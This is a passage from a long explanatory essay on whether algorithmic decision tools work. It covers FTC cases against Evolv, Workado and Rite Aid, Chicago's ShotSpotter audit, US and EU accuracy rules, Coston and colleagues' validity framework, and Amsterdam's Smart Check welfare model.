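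Evolv settled. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the court order, which bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms or labour costs without "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as objective work by qualified people, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. It does not set a minimum detection rate. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had bought 15 or more scanners or those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because a pilot that long had shown them what the scanners could do.

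Regulatory authority was easy to find in this case, as Raji and colleagues had predicted, but the schools that cancelled did not get their earlier payments back. In 2021 the Supreme Court had ruled that the section of the law used here allows orders against present and future violations but not repayment for past ones. Ferguson thought even the right to cancel was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority.

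Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the settlement does not establish that they were true. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), Evolv said that the agency "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The case was about marketing, and many customers stayed. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* quotes the computer scientist Rachel Greenstadt as saying that the gains were real but that there was "still a big gap between the promises and the reality".

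Customer satisfaction is not strong evidence that the scanners work, though. A Utah school district told KSL that its scanners were an "effective deterrent" and that fewer weapons had come onto campus since it installed them. If the district was counting the weapons it found, the drop could mean that students were bringing fewer weapons or that the scanners were missing some.

Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that the student injured in Utica had sued Evolv, arguing that the company had misrepresented its technology and was responsible for the stabbing. Because a scanner is a physical object, this product liability case largely avoids the question of whether software is a product. The student would still have to connect the injury to a defect in the scanner. Every detector will miss some knives, so a miss does not necessarily make the scanner defective, but the case for liability is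 stronger if the seller promised that it would miss none.

### Workado's AI-text detector

Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI program wrote a text, and advertised it as over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), tests showed that the underlying model was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text. Developers had trained or fine-tuned the model for academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. Truth in Advertising, a non-profit that monitors advertising, adds that Workado had neither built the model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers used.

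This is an unusually clean comparison of a claimed number with a measured one, and Truth in Advertising called the result "a hair better than a coin toss". Whether that description is right depends on what the 53% measures. The agency's analysis describes it as accuracy on AI-generated text, which would make it the tool's sensitivity, but an FTC press release describes it as accuracy on "general-purpose content". If it is the sensitivity, judging the tool also requires knowing how often it flags human writing. For example, if half of all submitted texts are AI-generated and the tool flags 53% of those and 1% of the human ones, about 98% of its flags are correct. If it instead flags half of the human ones, a flag is almost no evidence that a text is AI-generated.

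Either way, the evidence contradicts the advertisement, because a tool that misses 47% of AI-generated text is not 98% accurate on it. But a false claim does not prove that a product is useless. An editor who suspects a freelance writer of submitting AI-generated work would need the missing figure to decide whether to use the tool.

The FTC's final order against Workado, approved in August 2025, sets no accuracy threshold. It requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, and tell eligible customers about the settlement. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring writes that the standards for such evidence are still developing, and expects them to require information about how a company trained and tested its model. A single test on marketing copy would have exposed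 the problem with Workado's detector.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

A seller can avoid a deception case by making no promises about its product. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid bought facial recognition software from a vendor that made "no representations or warranties" about the software's accuracy and disclaimed responsibility for false identifications. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other offences. When a customer's face appeared to match an image on its watchlist, staff got an alert on their phones. Rite Aid usually told them to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

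In December 2023 the FTC brought a case over a facial recognition system against Rite Aid rather than the vendor, and alleged unfairness rather than deception. The complaint said the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single watchlist image in one five-day period, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another image that led to over 1,000 alerts in a few months, nearly 5% of the system's total for that period. Of those alerts, 99% came from around Los Angeles.

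These counts are persuasive even without a record of who the customers were, since no shoplifter could visit 130 stores across the country in five days. They set a minimum for the number of errors but do not give an error rate. Even a regulator with the power to demand all of Rite Aid's records could not have obtained a rate from them, because the company had not tested the software before using it, asked its vendors for test results or tracked false matches afterwards.

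The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The FTC also required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to have proof of accuracy before it deploys any similar system. This order is much closer than the other two to Raji and colleagues' position that a system must work before anyone uses it on the public. According to VentureBeat, Rite Aid replied that the allegations concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended more than three years earlier, before the investigation began.

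### Enforcement since 2025

The change of US administration has narrowed this kind of enforcement. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its past AI cases and seek to undo any orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the agency set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a dual approach in which the FTC acts less often over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about it.

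The Rytr decision does little to weaken Raji and colleagues' argument, because the complaint was that customers might misuse a tool that worked. The FTC has continued to bring deception cases. It began and finished the Workado case under the new administration, and in August 2026 it finalised orders totalling $930,000 against three firms over an advertising service that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices (FTC, 2026). According to the complaint against them, the service used no voice data and consisted of resold email lists.

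A case like Rite Aid's, in which the vendor made no false claim, would have to rest on unfairness. The Rytr decision does not rule that out, because the Rite Aid complaint described actual injuries rather than possible misuse. But a policy statement the agency proposed in July 2026 focuses on deception. DiResta explains that, under the statement, inaccurate outputs do not necessarily break the law by themselves, but a company may still deceive consumers by misstating how likely they are. A vendor that discloses a high error rate therefore faces less legal risk than one that exaggerates the accuracy of an equally bad product.

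### An audit of gunshot alerts in Chicago

Public auditors can investigate without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Chicago's police used ShotSpotter, a network of street microphones whose operators alert officers to probable gunfire. In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the city's Office of Inspector General examined what officers recorded after 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers found evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 cases, or about 9%. The auditors also found that some officers treated frequent alerts in an area as partial grounds for stopping people there.

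The company replied that the audit did not reflect badly on its accuracy, which it put at 97%. The two figures are compatible because the audit and the company treated missing information in opposite ways. People can fire a gun without leaving evidence, so some of the alerts without evidence must have been correct. The company relied on police customers to report mistakes, so it counted an alert as correct unless someone complained. Officers who find an empty street often can't tell whether there was a shot, and have little reason to report the alert as a mistake.

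Neither number therefore establishes how often an alert meant real gunfire. The auditors' figure is more useful for deciding whether the service is worth its cost, because it measures how often officers found evidence when they were sent out. The city would still need to compare that with what the same officers would have found by answering emergency calls alone.

### What current rules require

All these investigations came after the products were in use, but some rules also require evidence beforehand. For US federal agencies, the main ones are in an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum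 practices, including testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. They can waive these requirements in some circumstances. The memorandum does not bind state courts, city police departments or school districts, which buy many of the systems described so far.

Regulation is traditionally stricter in medicine, but it does not cover some decision-support software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. A 2016 law excludes software that gives recommendations to clinicians if it does not analyse medical images or signals and clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to relax its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The exclusion requires that clinicians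 be able to check the advice, but it does not require evidence that the advice is right or that busy clinicians do check it.

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must also state the accuracy level and the measures used in the instructions for use. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Shortly before that date, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), which takes the view that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls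 the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time.

Once the duties apply, a buyer will have a written accuracy figure to test, which the vendor in the Rite Aid case refused to give. But the duties require "appropriate" accuracy without setting a numerical threshold, and a provider can honestly report accuracy measured against a poor label, such as refused payments used as a stand-in for fraud.

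## Validity theory: Coston and colleagues on justified use

A correctly reported accuracy figure can still mislead a buyer if the label behind it is a poor proxy for the outcome that matters. Coston and colleagues address this problem in *A Validity Perspective*, first released in 2022 and published at a machine learning conference in 2023. They borrow their main ideas from psychology and education, where researchers have debated for a century what conclusions a test score justifies. They want an organisation to ask whether a predictive tool is appropriate for the decision at all before it builds or buys one, which is earlier than a regulator or journalist can usually step in.

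### What justified use requires

Coston and colleagues argue that an organisation can justify using a predictive tool for high-stakes decisions only if it has accounted for at least validity, value alignment and reliability. They first ask whether the organisation can translate the decision, or part of it, into a prediction problem, with data on both the outcome it wants to predict and the factors that would help predict it. If it can, they ask whether the model complies with the values of the people it affects and the people who use it, and then whether it will remain dependable as policies, populations and behaviour change.

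Validity comes before fairness because most fairness checks rely on the label. Suppose that 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and that the police arrest half of them in the first neighbourhood but a quarter in the second. The re-arrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A model that predicts re-arrest with perfect calibration will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although they are no more likely to reoffend. An auditor who compares the scores with re-arrests will find them equally accurate in both places and may well pass the tool as fair.

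Coston and colleagues call validity a prerequisite for values such as fairness. This claim is convincing for any kind of fairness that auditors measure by counting errors, but weaker for other values. People could object to Idaho keeping its disability formula secret, for example, without knowing how well the formula worked. Validity also does not strictly come before values, because choosing what to predict is partly a choice about values. A child-welfare agency has to decide whether "harm" includes a lack of food or heating that the parents cannot afford, and data cannot settle that question.

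### Where the types of validity come from

In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley wrote that the problem of validity is "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* (2011), this view prevailed for the first half of the century. It is hard to apply to things nobody can observe, such as intelligence or a child's risk of neglect, because there is no standard to check the measurement against.

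Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl offered a way around this in 1955 with the idea of construct validity. On this view, as Messick explains in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a score is one of many possible indicators of a construct and neither equals nor defines it. Researchers test the score by checking whether it relates to other things as theory predicts. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two such checks, now known as convergent and discriminant validity. Coston and colleagues cite Campbell's 1957 work on the validity of experiments for the terms internal and external validity.

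Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service, later argued that the various kinds of validity were all aspects of construct validity. He named two main threats to it, and both are common in decision-support systems. A measure can be too narrow, as when medical costs leave out untreated illnesses. It can also pick up things unrelated to the construct, as when reports to a child-welfare hotline depend partly on how closely neighbours and officials watch a family.

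Coston and colleagues translate these ideas into questions about predictive tools. Some of the examples here are theirs, and others come from systems described earlier.

| Type of validity | Question | Decision-support example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | A criminality score based on photographs of faces does not |
| Content | Do experts think that the measure covers the construct? | Doctors may object that medical costs leave out untreated illness |
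| Convergent | Does it agree with another measure of the same construct? | Refusals of benefit claims should match what a thorough investigation of the same claims finds |
| Discriminant | Can it tell the construct from a related one? | A neglect score should do more than identify poor families |
| Predictive | Does it predict a related event later on? | Children with high risk scores should later have more hospital visits for injuries |
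| Internal | Do defensible causal links connect the features with the target? | The type of camera that took a photograph has no such link with crime |
| External | Does the result hold for other people, places and times? | A loan model from one country may fail in another |

A measure that lacks face validity, meaning that it looks absurd, is probably invalid, but one that looks sensible may be invalid too. Convergent validity, or agreement with a second measure, is also inconclusive because both measures may share the same flaws. If investigators work from the same incomplete documents as the staff who refused a claim, the two groups will often reach the same wrong conclusion.

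Coston and colleagues define discriminant validity in two slightly different ways. They first ask whether measures of two supposedly unrelated concepts are in fact unrelated. Later, in their protocol, they ask whether a measure can distinguish the construct from a related but different concept. The second version is more useful here because poverty and neglect are related. A good neglect score will correlate somewhat with poverty, and an agency needs to know whether the score also distinguishes poor children who are neglected from those who are not.

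Coston and colleagues illustrate predictive validity with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps hotline workers in a Pennsylvania county by estimating the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home. Researchers found that children with higher scores at the time of a report also had a higher risk of a later emergency visit or hospital stay because of injury, and concluded that placement in foster care was a reasonable proxy for harm. Hospital records are better evidence than other child-welfare records would be, because hospital staff do not decide which families the agency investigates. But they provide little evidence about neglect that leaves no injury.

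Of the types of validity that Coston and colleagues adapt for their protocol, internal validity has changed most. For Campbell, it concerned whether an experiment's conclusion held in the experiment itself. Coston and colleagues use it to ask whether each feature has a defensible causal relationship with the target. This is a sensible safeguard against accidental correlations, although a feature can predict the target without causing it, as a barometer predicts rain.

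### Three misalignments

Coston and colleagues sort the common threats to validity into three groups, according to whether the features, the target or the population is wrong.

Attribute misalignment arises when developers use features with no plausible link to the outcome, often because those are the data they have. The link can be indirect: race is a well-established risk factor for death from COVID-19, and one plausible reason is that it affects access to healthcare. Allowing indirect links makes the test rather easy to pass, since a determined developer can think of one for almost any feature. It is therefore more important to ask for evidence of the link, as the protocol does, than for a plausible explanation.

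In target misalignment, the model predicts something other than what people think it predicts, usually because it relies on a proxy, such as re-arrest in place of crime. A model may also predict only one of several things that matter. A hotline worker wants to prevent both immediate danger and long-term neglect, so a model of immediate danger could do well in testing and still lead to worse decisions overall.

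A third cause is easier to miss: the decision itself can change the outcome. The hotline worker needs to know the risk of harm without an investigation, but the records show what happens without one only for the reports that the agency did not investigate. Suppose that past workers investigated a share e of the reports with a given set of features, choosing among them more or less at random. A model trained on the recorded outcomes then learns:

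learned risk = e × risk with investigation + (1 − e) × risk without investigation

In an invented example, children in one group have a 40% risk of harm if nobody investigates and a 10% risk if somebody does, because the family gets help. Past workers investigated 90% of these reports, so the model predicts a 13% risk (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%). Children in a second group have a 20% risk, and workers never investigated them, so the model predicts 20%. It ranks the second group as riskier, although the first group is at twice the risk without help. An agency that followed the scores would stop investigating the families it had been helping most. Better records of harm would not prevent this, because the example already assumes perfect records.

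Population misalignment means that the people in the data differ from the people on whom staff will use the model. Lenders learn about defaults only from applicants who got a loan, and courts learn about re-arrests only from defendants they released. Such selective labels can hide unfairness as well as inaccuracy. Coston and colleagues cite an analysis of police stops in New York City that found no disparities in error rates among people whom officers had stopped, but significant disparities across all residents. Their earlier work on consumer lending similarly found that data on approved applicants notably understated the disparities among all applicants.

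Statistical methods can correct for some of this, but many assume that the data include every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. That assumption is doubtful for a hotline, where a worker may react to something in the caller's account that is never recorded.

Populations also change over time, or when a company takes a model to a new country. Every model is trained on past data and used to predict the future, so Coston and colleagues accept that perfect alignment is generally impossible and focus mainly on how large the misalignment is.

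### The protocol

To help organisations answer it, Coston and colleagues sketch a set of questions for developers, managers, front-line staff and community members to discuss. They chose open questions because a yes-or-no checklist can encourage people to "deploy by default". They illustrate the questions with made-up answers from an agency considering a model for its child-welfare hotline.

The first part describes the task of a hotline worker, who reads the caller's allegations and the administrative records on everyone involved, then decides whether the agency should investigate. An investigation is warranted if the worker suspects that the child is in immediate danger or at risk of future harm or neglect.

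The second part covers construct validity. Its first question is what the agency would ask an oracle that knew the future, and the sample answer is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency then compares this ideal outcome with those in its records, and has to choose between two candidates. One is a second report to the hotline within, say, six months. The agency would have this outcome for every child, but people can report a family when nothing is wrong, and can fail to report real harm. They are also more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the true risk. The other candidate is removal from home within, say, two years. This is more serious, but the records show it only for families whom the agency investigated, either at once or after a later report, so it is missing for many of the children the agency decided not to investigate.

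Next, the agency has to give evidence that the features it uses are relevant. For example, an earlier finding of neglect may be a risk factor, and regular care from a grandmother may protect a child.

The part on external validity compares the training data, all reports from 2015 to 2020, with the reports the hotline will receive over the next five years. In the example, a change in the law in mid-2019 required teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse. Calls increased, and some of the new ones probably concerned families nobody would have reported before. The answer identifies this problem but gives no remedy. One option would be to train the model on reports from before the change and test it on later ones.

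Finally, the agency hopes to use a model to summarise administrative records, which hotline workers rarely have time to read in full. If the records contain signs of risk that the caller did not mention, the model might flag a child whom the worker would otherwise have missed.

The example shows how much an agency can learn before anyone writes code, but also that the protocol has some gaps. The oracle question leaves out what the agency will do in the meantime. An oracle that foresaw a successful investigation would truthfully answer that the child will be safe, and the worker might then decide that no investigation was needed. The agency should ask whether the child will suffer harm if nobody investigates, which is how Coston and colleagues describe the target elsewhere in the paper. It could also ask whether an investigation would help, which is closer to the hotline's purpose.

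The protocol also has no pass mark. An agency could answer every question honestly, list several serious misalignments and go ahead anyway. Coston and colleagues say that the protocol cannot justify a tool on its own, and suggest that an independent board could review the answers, much as ethics boards review research on human subjects.

Educational testing offers another safeguard. In a 2023 article for teachers in Phi Delta Kappan, Greg Thompson, Leslie Rutkowski and David Rutkowski advise schools to state the opposite of each claim they want to make from test data, and to look harder for evidence of it. They also ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher. A test that developers validated as a measure of pupils' achievement across a state needs a new, strong argument before a school uses it to dismiss teachers. Similarly, the hotline agency could be asked to argue that its model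 mainly detects which families attract reports, and to look for evidence that would rule this out.

### From the sketch to a guidebook

Coston and colleagues did not try out the protocol with practitioners in the 2023 paper. The same five researchers later worked with public agencies, as *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes. They interviewed 21 people from public agencies or with similar professional experience, including managers, developers and front-line workers, and held design sessions with them and 11 community advocates. They produced a list of 132 questions to discuss before an agency commits to a tool.

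Only 18 of the 132 questions are about data and modelling, while 52 are about goals and intended use, 38 about social and legal matters, and 24 about how the organisation will run the tool. The questions on goals still address validity, as they cover how rare the predicted event is and what assumptions lie behind the chosen outcome. They also fill a gap in the earlier protocol by covering how the tool compares with the status quo and whether the agency can demonstrate that the tool improves outcomes.

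The interviews suggest why agencies might need such questions. One participant worried about an "unexamined belief that an algorithm is always an improvement". Another said managers had asked for a model to guide fraud investigations. The participant's team tried to talk the managers out of it because the model would have produced many false positives and an investigation is highly intrusive.

Kawakami and colleagues propose a process in which a facilitator chooses the topics and invites the relevant staff to a workshop. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the main arguments against it and any work still to do, and the agency publishes the report for comment. The researchers first planned to require consensus, but participants thought this impractical. Front-line workers disagreed about how they should take part. One wanted attendance to be compulsory so that the workshops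 would not attract only a self-selected few, and some wanted to meet among themselves first because they might not feel safe criticising a tool in front of managers.

This is good evidence about what people in these agencies want to discuss, but it doesn't show that the discussions lead to better decisions, which the researchers leave to future pilots. The sample was also small and probably unusually willing, since only four of the 19 agencies contacted took part. The guidebook's project page still describes version 1 as a work in progress. A useful trial would give the guidebook to some agencies and not others, then compare which proposals they dropped or changed and how the remaining tools performed.

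### Do consequences belong to validity?

Suppose a school's dropout score correctly identifies the pupils who will leave, but the advising they receive doesn't help them. Testing specialists disagree about whether such a score is valid.

Messick would count the failure against it, because he defined validity as a judgement about both the interpretation of a score and the actions people take based on that score. The social consequences of using a test were therefore part of the evidence. In *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1998) bases the legitimacy of test use on reliability, validity and fairness. These are close to Coston and colleagues' three requirements, but Messick puts all three under construct validity.

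Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a much narrower definition in 2004. They considered a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. They accepted that a valid test might then be unreliable, biased or poor at prediction, and that researchers would have to study those problems under other names.

Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, objects that a score usually has several causes. For example, an intelligence test score may reflect both intelligence and practice with similar questions. The objection is more pressing for the hotline. Harm to children causes some repeat reports, so repeat reports could meet the narrow definition even if prejudice and poverty caused most of the differences between families.

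Shepard also argues that it is too late to narrow the word, because courts and the public have learned that "valid" means fit for a purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose staff for better jobs. These disadvantaged black workers, and the company had no evidence that the tests were related to job performance. A year later, in *Larry P. v. Riles*, a federal court in California stopped schools from using IQ tests to place black children in special classes with a dead-end curriculum. Shepard explains that the test might have been a valid measure of intelligence elsewhere, but it was not valid for deciding whether a child could benefit from ordinary lessons.

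The professional standards for testing in the United States mostly support Shepard's view. The 2014 edition defines validity in terms of "the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses". A presentation by the National Assessment Governing Board quotes the 1999 edition as saying that validation should show whether the expected benefits of a test are realised. But the presentation also calls consequences the most controversial kind of evidence in the standards. Center for Assessment's *Face It* reports that some measurement professionals still resist including consequences.

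Medical educators make a simpler case for studying consequences. *Consequences Validity Evidence* (2025) compares educational assessments with clinical tests, which doctors should not perform if the result will not change what they do. On this view, an assessment is a kind of intervention and should be evaluated as one. The same is true of a risk score, which an organisation buys to change decisions.

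Coston and colleagues fall somewhere between the two sides. They cite Messick's broad concept with approval, but define a valid model as one that closely reflects what its designer intends to measure. They discuss most consequences under value alignment and reliability.

For decision-support systems, it is probably more useful to keep the questions separate, as long as somebody answers them all. If the school just calls its dropout score invalid, it may pay for a new model when it needs better advising. Messick himself distinguished harm caused by a flawed measure from harm that follows from an accurate one, and treated the second as a problem of social policy. The narrow definition is dangerous mostly when vendors use it to sell tools. A vendor can call a tool "validated" because it predicts re-arrest, and a judge may take this to mean the tool is suitable for deciding who goes to jail,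 so buyers should ask what the vendor validated it for.

### Starting from theory or from failures

Raji and colleagues traced the causes of past failures, whereas Coston and colleagues ask what could go wrong with a proposed system, so they can object before anyone gets hurt. They can also find problems that would never become news. For example, incident databases are unlikely to include honest claimants whom benefit staff wrongly refuse, but asking about the label would expose the problem.

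The two approaches overlap more than this suggests. Both reject software meant to infer criminality from faces, and Coston and colleagues cite *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* as part of a growing demand to examine whether predictive tools are appropriate. Their protocol might even have revealed Idaho's discarded records, since it includes a question about whether anyone filtered the training data. It would have been much less help with the unsuitable photographs that Las Vegas police fed into their facial recognition system, or with a bookkeeping service whose AI was largely fictitious. Collections of real cases are better than theory at revealing careless use and false advertising.

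Coston and colleagues also face a problem that Raji and colleagues had noticed. If validity depends on what the designer intends to measure, a designer can make a tool valid by aiming to measure less. A company that promises only to predict re-arrest meets its own standard if its tool does that, just as a vendor can meet a modest specification without solving the buyer's problem. The protocol partly avoids this by starting with the decision and the people who make it. A judge who needs to know whether a defendant will commit a crime can then reject a re-arrest score, even if it predicts re-arrest well.

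## Values and reliability: why a valid score may not be enough

Even a score that measures exactly what a decision-maker wants to know can lead to bad decisions. The decision-maker may have other goals, the people affected may object to the goal, or the score may stop working after a year. Coston and colleagues deal with most of these problems under value alignment and reliability, their two requirements for justified use besides validity.

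### Goals that the model leaves out

Suppose a company uses a model that predicts perfectly how much each applicant for a sales job would sell. One applicant would sell £500,000 a year but cost colleagues £150,000 in lost business, and another would sell £400,000 and cost them nothing. The model correctly ranks the first applicant higher, but hiring that applicant leaves the company £50,000 worse off. Coston and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias, where a tool does worse on an organisation's combined goals than a test on one of them suggested.

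The company could fix this by predicting sales minus losses, because both are in pounds. A court has no common unit for public safety and the liberty of people awaiting trial, so it has to decide how much each matters.

Developers often make such choices without anyone noticing. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that public agencies often fail to see that they are delegating policy-making when they buy a tool. Even a small change in the target can matter. Some schools use Navigate, a product that predicts which students will drop out, to predict whether a student will still be enrolled next autumn, and others use it to predict whether the student will graduate within four years. A student who takes a fifth year because of a job is a success by the first standard and a failure by the second.

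People also need a way to challenge decisions about them, which researchers call contestability. Wang and colleagues say this requires an explanation, access to the data and details of the model, and a practical way to get errors corrected. They report that wrong criminal records have led to wrong scores from COMPAS, a risk tool used in many US courts, and that defendants cannot correct the information it uses. Proper appeals take staff time, so a vendor's promised savings may depend on few people appealing.

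### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang and colleagues coined the term "predictive optimization" for making decisions about people based on machine-learning predictions about their future. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight that were widely used and had serious consequences. They raised seven objections to the practice.

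| Objection | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is not intervention | An accurate forecast does not show which action would help | A student may be likely to leave because of a planned move to another city |
| Target-construct mismatch | The recorded outcome differs from the thing that matters | Sales figures leave out how an employee treats customers |
| Distribution shift | The people scored differ from the people in the training data | A hiring model learns only from people the company already employs |
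| Limits to prediction | Chance and unrecorded facts affect what people do | A model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Unequal performance | Technical fixes cannot satisfy every definition of fairness | COMPAS has unequal false positive rates for different groups |
| Lack of contestability | Proper appeals use up the time that the tool saves | Few defendants could understand or check a COMPAS score |
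| Strategic behaviour | People adapt to whatever the model rewards | Applicants fill their CVs with words from the job advertisement |

Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems usually fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise. Under the proposal mentioned earlier, such systems would be presumed illegitimate until developers and the organisations using them had answered all seven objections.

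The evidence for the general claim is uneven. Wang and colleagues checked each of the eight systems against each objection, 56 combinations in all. In their February 2023 draft, they found concrete evidence for 22 and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other 34. Two heavily studied systems, COMPAS and the Allegheny child-welfare tool, account for 12 of the 22. Wang and colleagues blame developers' secrecy for many of the gaps. They may be right, and secrecy is a reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't show that a tool is flawed. They also recorded only whether a flaw exists, not how much harm it does. As they acknowledge, some mismatch between target and construct is almost unavoidable, so finding one cannot be enough to condemn a tool.

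Wang and colleagues' argument about the burden of proof is stronger, because it does not depend on every system being bad. The developer and the agency have the data, while a claimant or campaigner usually does not. Wang and colleagues would also demand more justification when a government makes the decision, when people cannot go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a burden such as jail. A travel company that predicts who might want a holiday would need much less justification.

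In the abstract of their 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues changed their thesis statement from calling the systems "presumptively illegitimate" to arguing that they "fail on [their] own terms". This makes the developer's own claims the standard, much as the law on deceptive marketing does.

A presumption against a tool favours whatever the organisation would use instead. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. They suggest simpler models, fixed priority categories, lotteries among qualified applicants, and reducing the scarcity itself. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model is a good test of this argument because the city tried to address many of the objections in advance and also measured its own staff's bias.

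### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to refer the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), reported jointly by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

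Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, partly because of an algorithm, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and gave it 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. It also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted Deloitte and its own data protection officer.

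The city published its plans as well. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate if necessary, and a third would make the final decision. Staff would also get training and instructions to discourage them from trusting the model too readily.

Smart Check does not quite fit Wang and colleagues' definition, because it did not forecast a later event. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations to recognise applications that staff would consider worth investigating. The label was therefore the judgement of the city's employees, which the city admitted was partly subjective.

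#### The clients' objections

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, heard about the plan in late 2021 and asked the city to stop in March 2022. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms without enough transparency or democratic control. The council said only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

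The city removed age and some other inputs but carried on with the model. The council could influence how the model worked but not whether the city had one. Council members and other advocates thought that welfare recipients had more serious problems, such as the cost of living and the constant need to document changes in their lives. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model could use some of the same data for a different goal.

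#### Measuring and correcting the bias

In 2022 Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of how the original model treated people with and without Dutch citizenship.

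| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows a bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

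No adjustment could have made every measure equal. Let p be the share of a group's applications that need investigating, s the share of those that the model flags, and d the share of its flags that are wrong. Then:

share of applicants wrongly flagged = s × p × d / (1 − d)

The figures in the table imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Even if s and d had been the same for both groups, the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 27% more often. The difference in p may be misleading, since investigators may have been stricter with non-Dutch applicants.

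The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had needed investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. It did the opposite for applications that had not needed investigating. This weakened the link between nationality and the label and removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents. De Zwart warned that the model could still treat smaller groups unfairly, such as women with a migration background.

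#### The live pilot

Internal tests suggested that the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and in 2023 the city used it on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, it flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The biases had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

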